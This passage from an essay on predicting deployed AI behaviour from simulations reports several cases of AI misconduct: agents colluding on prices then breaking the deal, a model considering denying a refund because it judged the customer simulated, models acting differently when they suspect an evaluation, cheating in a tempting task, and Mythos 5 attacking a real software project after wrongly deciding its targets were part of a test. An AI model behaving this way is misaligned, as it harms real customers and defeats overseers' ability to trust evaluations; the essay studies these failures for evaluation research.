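A later version of the simulation runs for a full simulated year, with hostile suppliers and other problems based on real deployments, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. This makes it a better test of the next agent, but the developers first learned about some of these problems from real use. A competitive version has revealed misconduct that a single office shop couldn't. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a simulated year with three rival machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

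Real customers have also kept finding weaknesses. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about the company's work since then, Petersson (2026) describes a café in Stockholm where Google's Gemini agreed to a 99% discount. GPT-5.5, which replaced it, was much harder to manipulate. But it also refused to give a free item to someone who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers, an offer Petersson thought might have been a good deal.

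### When the model suspects that the user isn't real

Petersson also describes a simulated run in which Anthropic's Claude Fable considered refusing a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and so couldn't be harmed. A tester would learn little from this run about how the model treats a real customer with the same complaint.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails in 1% of real conversations but in only 0.2% of those it takes for tests, and that it recognises 90% of simulated users. The measured rate is

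0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.28%

A developer who ran a million simulated months would get a very precise estimate of 0.28%. The only ways to get nearer to 1% are to make the simulated users harder to recognise or to train a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. Long rollouts may make the estimate less accurate, because every extra turn gives the model another chance to notice something odd, such as the excessive politeness of many simulated users.

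Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model could tell tests from real use, because it might have the same thought just as often in real use. To judge how much the tests are worth, one would need to know how often it does, and how the model's behaviour differs between tests and real use.

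Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come a little closer to measuring behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model using readings of Mythos's internal activity linked Mythos's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Without knowing the direction of the effect, readers can't tell whether to adjust Anthropic's results up or down.

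Models can behave worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar production situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved the results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between evaluation and production was largest in the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose. A model that believes it is being graded on finishing a task may ignore a warning that it would heed in production.

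A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 the same line lowered it only from 57% to 53%. The results may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line reveals part of the test's purpose as well as that it is a test. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. But if the difference between the two versions is real, a developer can't assume that a correction measured on one model will suit its successor.

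Models also make the opposite mistake and take real people for simulated ones. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during one of AISI's security tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. This seems right, because a model that excuses itself this way in a test may use the same excuse with a customer. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is therefore a much stronger reason to discount good behaviour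 than bad behaviour.

### Who the user seems to be

A model can also respond to the identity of the person it is talking to. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model reads. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with the research lab Transluce on how models use such clues. They gave Claude 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known AI people, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude's tasks were unrelated to the user's identity: it predicted its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and handled requests that might be harmful.

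On average, the differences were small. With the names of well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it marked answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. A few names had much larger effects. With the name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Across 24 models from several companies, her name lowered 22 models' confidence in their own behaviour, 16 of them significantly.

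In the main experiment, a judge model found that the models remarked on the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials, so a developer who searched their written reasoning would have missed the effect.

Zhong and colleagues point out that tests with invented names and companies may miss behaviour that depends on real ones. This hardly matters for an ordinary forecast, because nearly all users are unknown to the model and the average shifts are small. It matters more for rare failures that involve powerful people, and for tests that staff carry out under their own names. Unknown people with addresses at AI organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction as famous people, so a month of use by an employee isn't quite the same as a month of use by a customer. The study covers short tasks, and Zhong and colleagues leave open whether the effects grow over longer ones. The effects could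 grow, since products with a memory collect facts about a person for months, while a simulated user starts with only what its persona contains.

### What each remedy can catch, and how soon

Defenders of simulation can accept that people's use of a model changes after release. They can use newer data, make the test more realistic, release the model in stages, and check every forecast against what happens.

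Using recent data is the best way to handle a changing mix of users and topics. If a developer replays last week's conversations instead of last winter's, the forecast reflects a shift within about a week of its appearance. But it can't reflect a use that the old product didn't allow. The agent running the Stockholm café mistook this kind of missing data for a lack of demand when Andon Labs asked it to justify its opening hours. It replied that they were the best possible because the records showed no sales at any other time, but the café had never been open at any other time. Similarly, logs from a chatbot that can't make payments don't show what people will do when it can.

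Testers can close part of that gap before release by connecting the simulation to the tools the product is about to get. This shows how the model handles a failed payment, but not how many people will trust it to pay their rent. Realistic tools also give a model less reason to suspect a test. Petersson's team copies a real business at a given moment, including the agent's whole history, and continues from there in simulation. The agents showed far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The team can also replay a real event many times. Gemini, running a radio station, had agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 replays of the request for each model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, though with only 25 replays their true rates could still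 be as high as about 11%.

A model tested on a history copied from another model may not treat it as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted replies that Claude Opus 4.5 hadn't written and that went against its preferences. When asked, the model detected them in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often drifted back to their usual answers without mentioning the insertion. A new model that reads weeks of its predecessor's decisions could do the same, and the test would then not show how it continues that history or what it would have done with a history of its own.

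Staged release is the only one of these remedies that produces data from D(θ₂) while most people still have the old model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes moving from sandboxes to closely monitored internal use and then to external deployment. A further step would be to give the new model to a random 1% of users. If all users together send a hundred million messages a day, this group would send about a million, and a fault that occurs once in 200,000 messages would appear about 25 times in five days. That is enough to check the forecast for such a fault, including the effect of any immediate change in what people ask for.

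Slow changes take as long to appear in the 1% as they would in everyone. In the example of the two kinds of job, the developer would still wait six months to see the failure rate reach 0.86%, but far fewer people would have encountered those failures by then. The developer could also release the model widely and keep a random 1% of users on the old one. Both groups would experience the same news, holidays and school terms, so a growing difference between them would come from the release. This solves the problem of time in Perdomo and colleagues' framework, but it leaves some customers with an outdated product.

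Releasing a model to a random 1% of users can hide changes in use that spread from person to person. In Project Vend, customers cited discounts that others had received to argue for their own, which works only if they deal with the same agent. Users who don't know each other would also seldom pass on a trick. A developer could catch these changes sooner by releasing the model to whole offices or towns at a time. The newsroom provided a similar test of Claudius within three weeks.

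Monitoring can pick up all these changes, but only once they have started, and only if they leave traces that a judge model can read. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal use alongside replay, fixed tests and adversarial audits. A developer could score each frozen forecast several times, perhaps after two weeks, three months and six months, and use the pattern of errors to help work out why the forecast was wrong. If the forecast was 0.29% and the rate is 0.6% in the first days, the simulation is probably at fault, since people have barely had time to change how they use the system. A rate that starts at 0.33% and keeps climbing suggests that people are using the system differently. However, the first days can themselves be unusual. The Stockholm café opened to newspaper coverage and unusual demand, which is one reason we can't tell from Petersson's figures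 whether GPT-5.5 ran it better than Gemini had.

Monitors may be getting less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they expected. Developers therefore need some checks that don't depend on reading a model's text, such as records of refund requests, deleted files and complaints, and surveys of the people who use the system.
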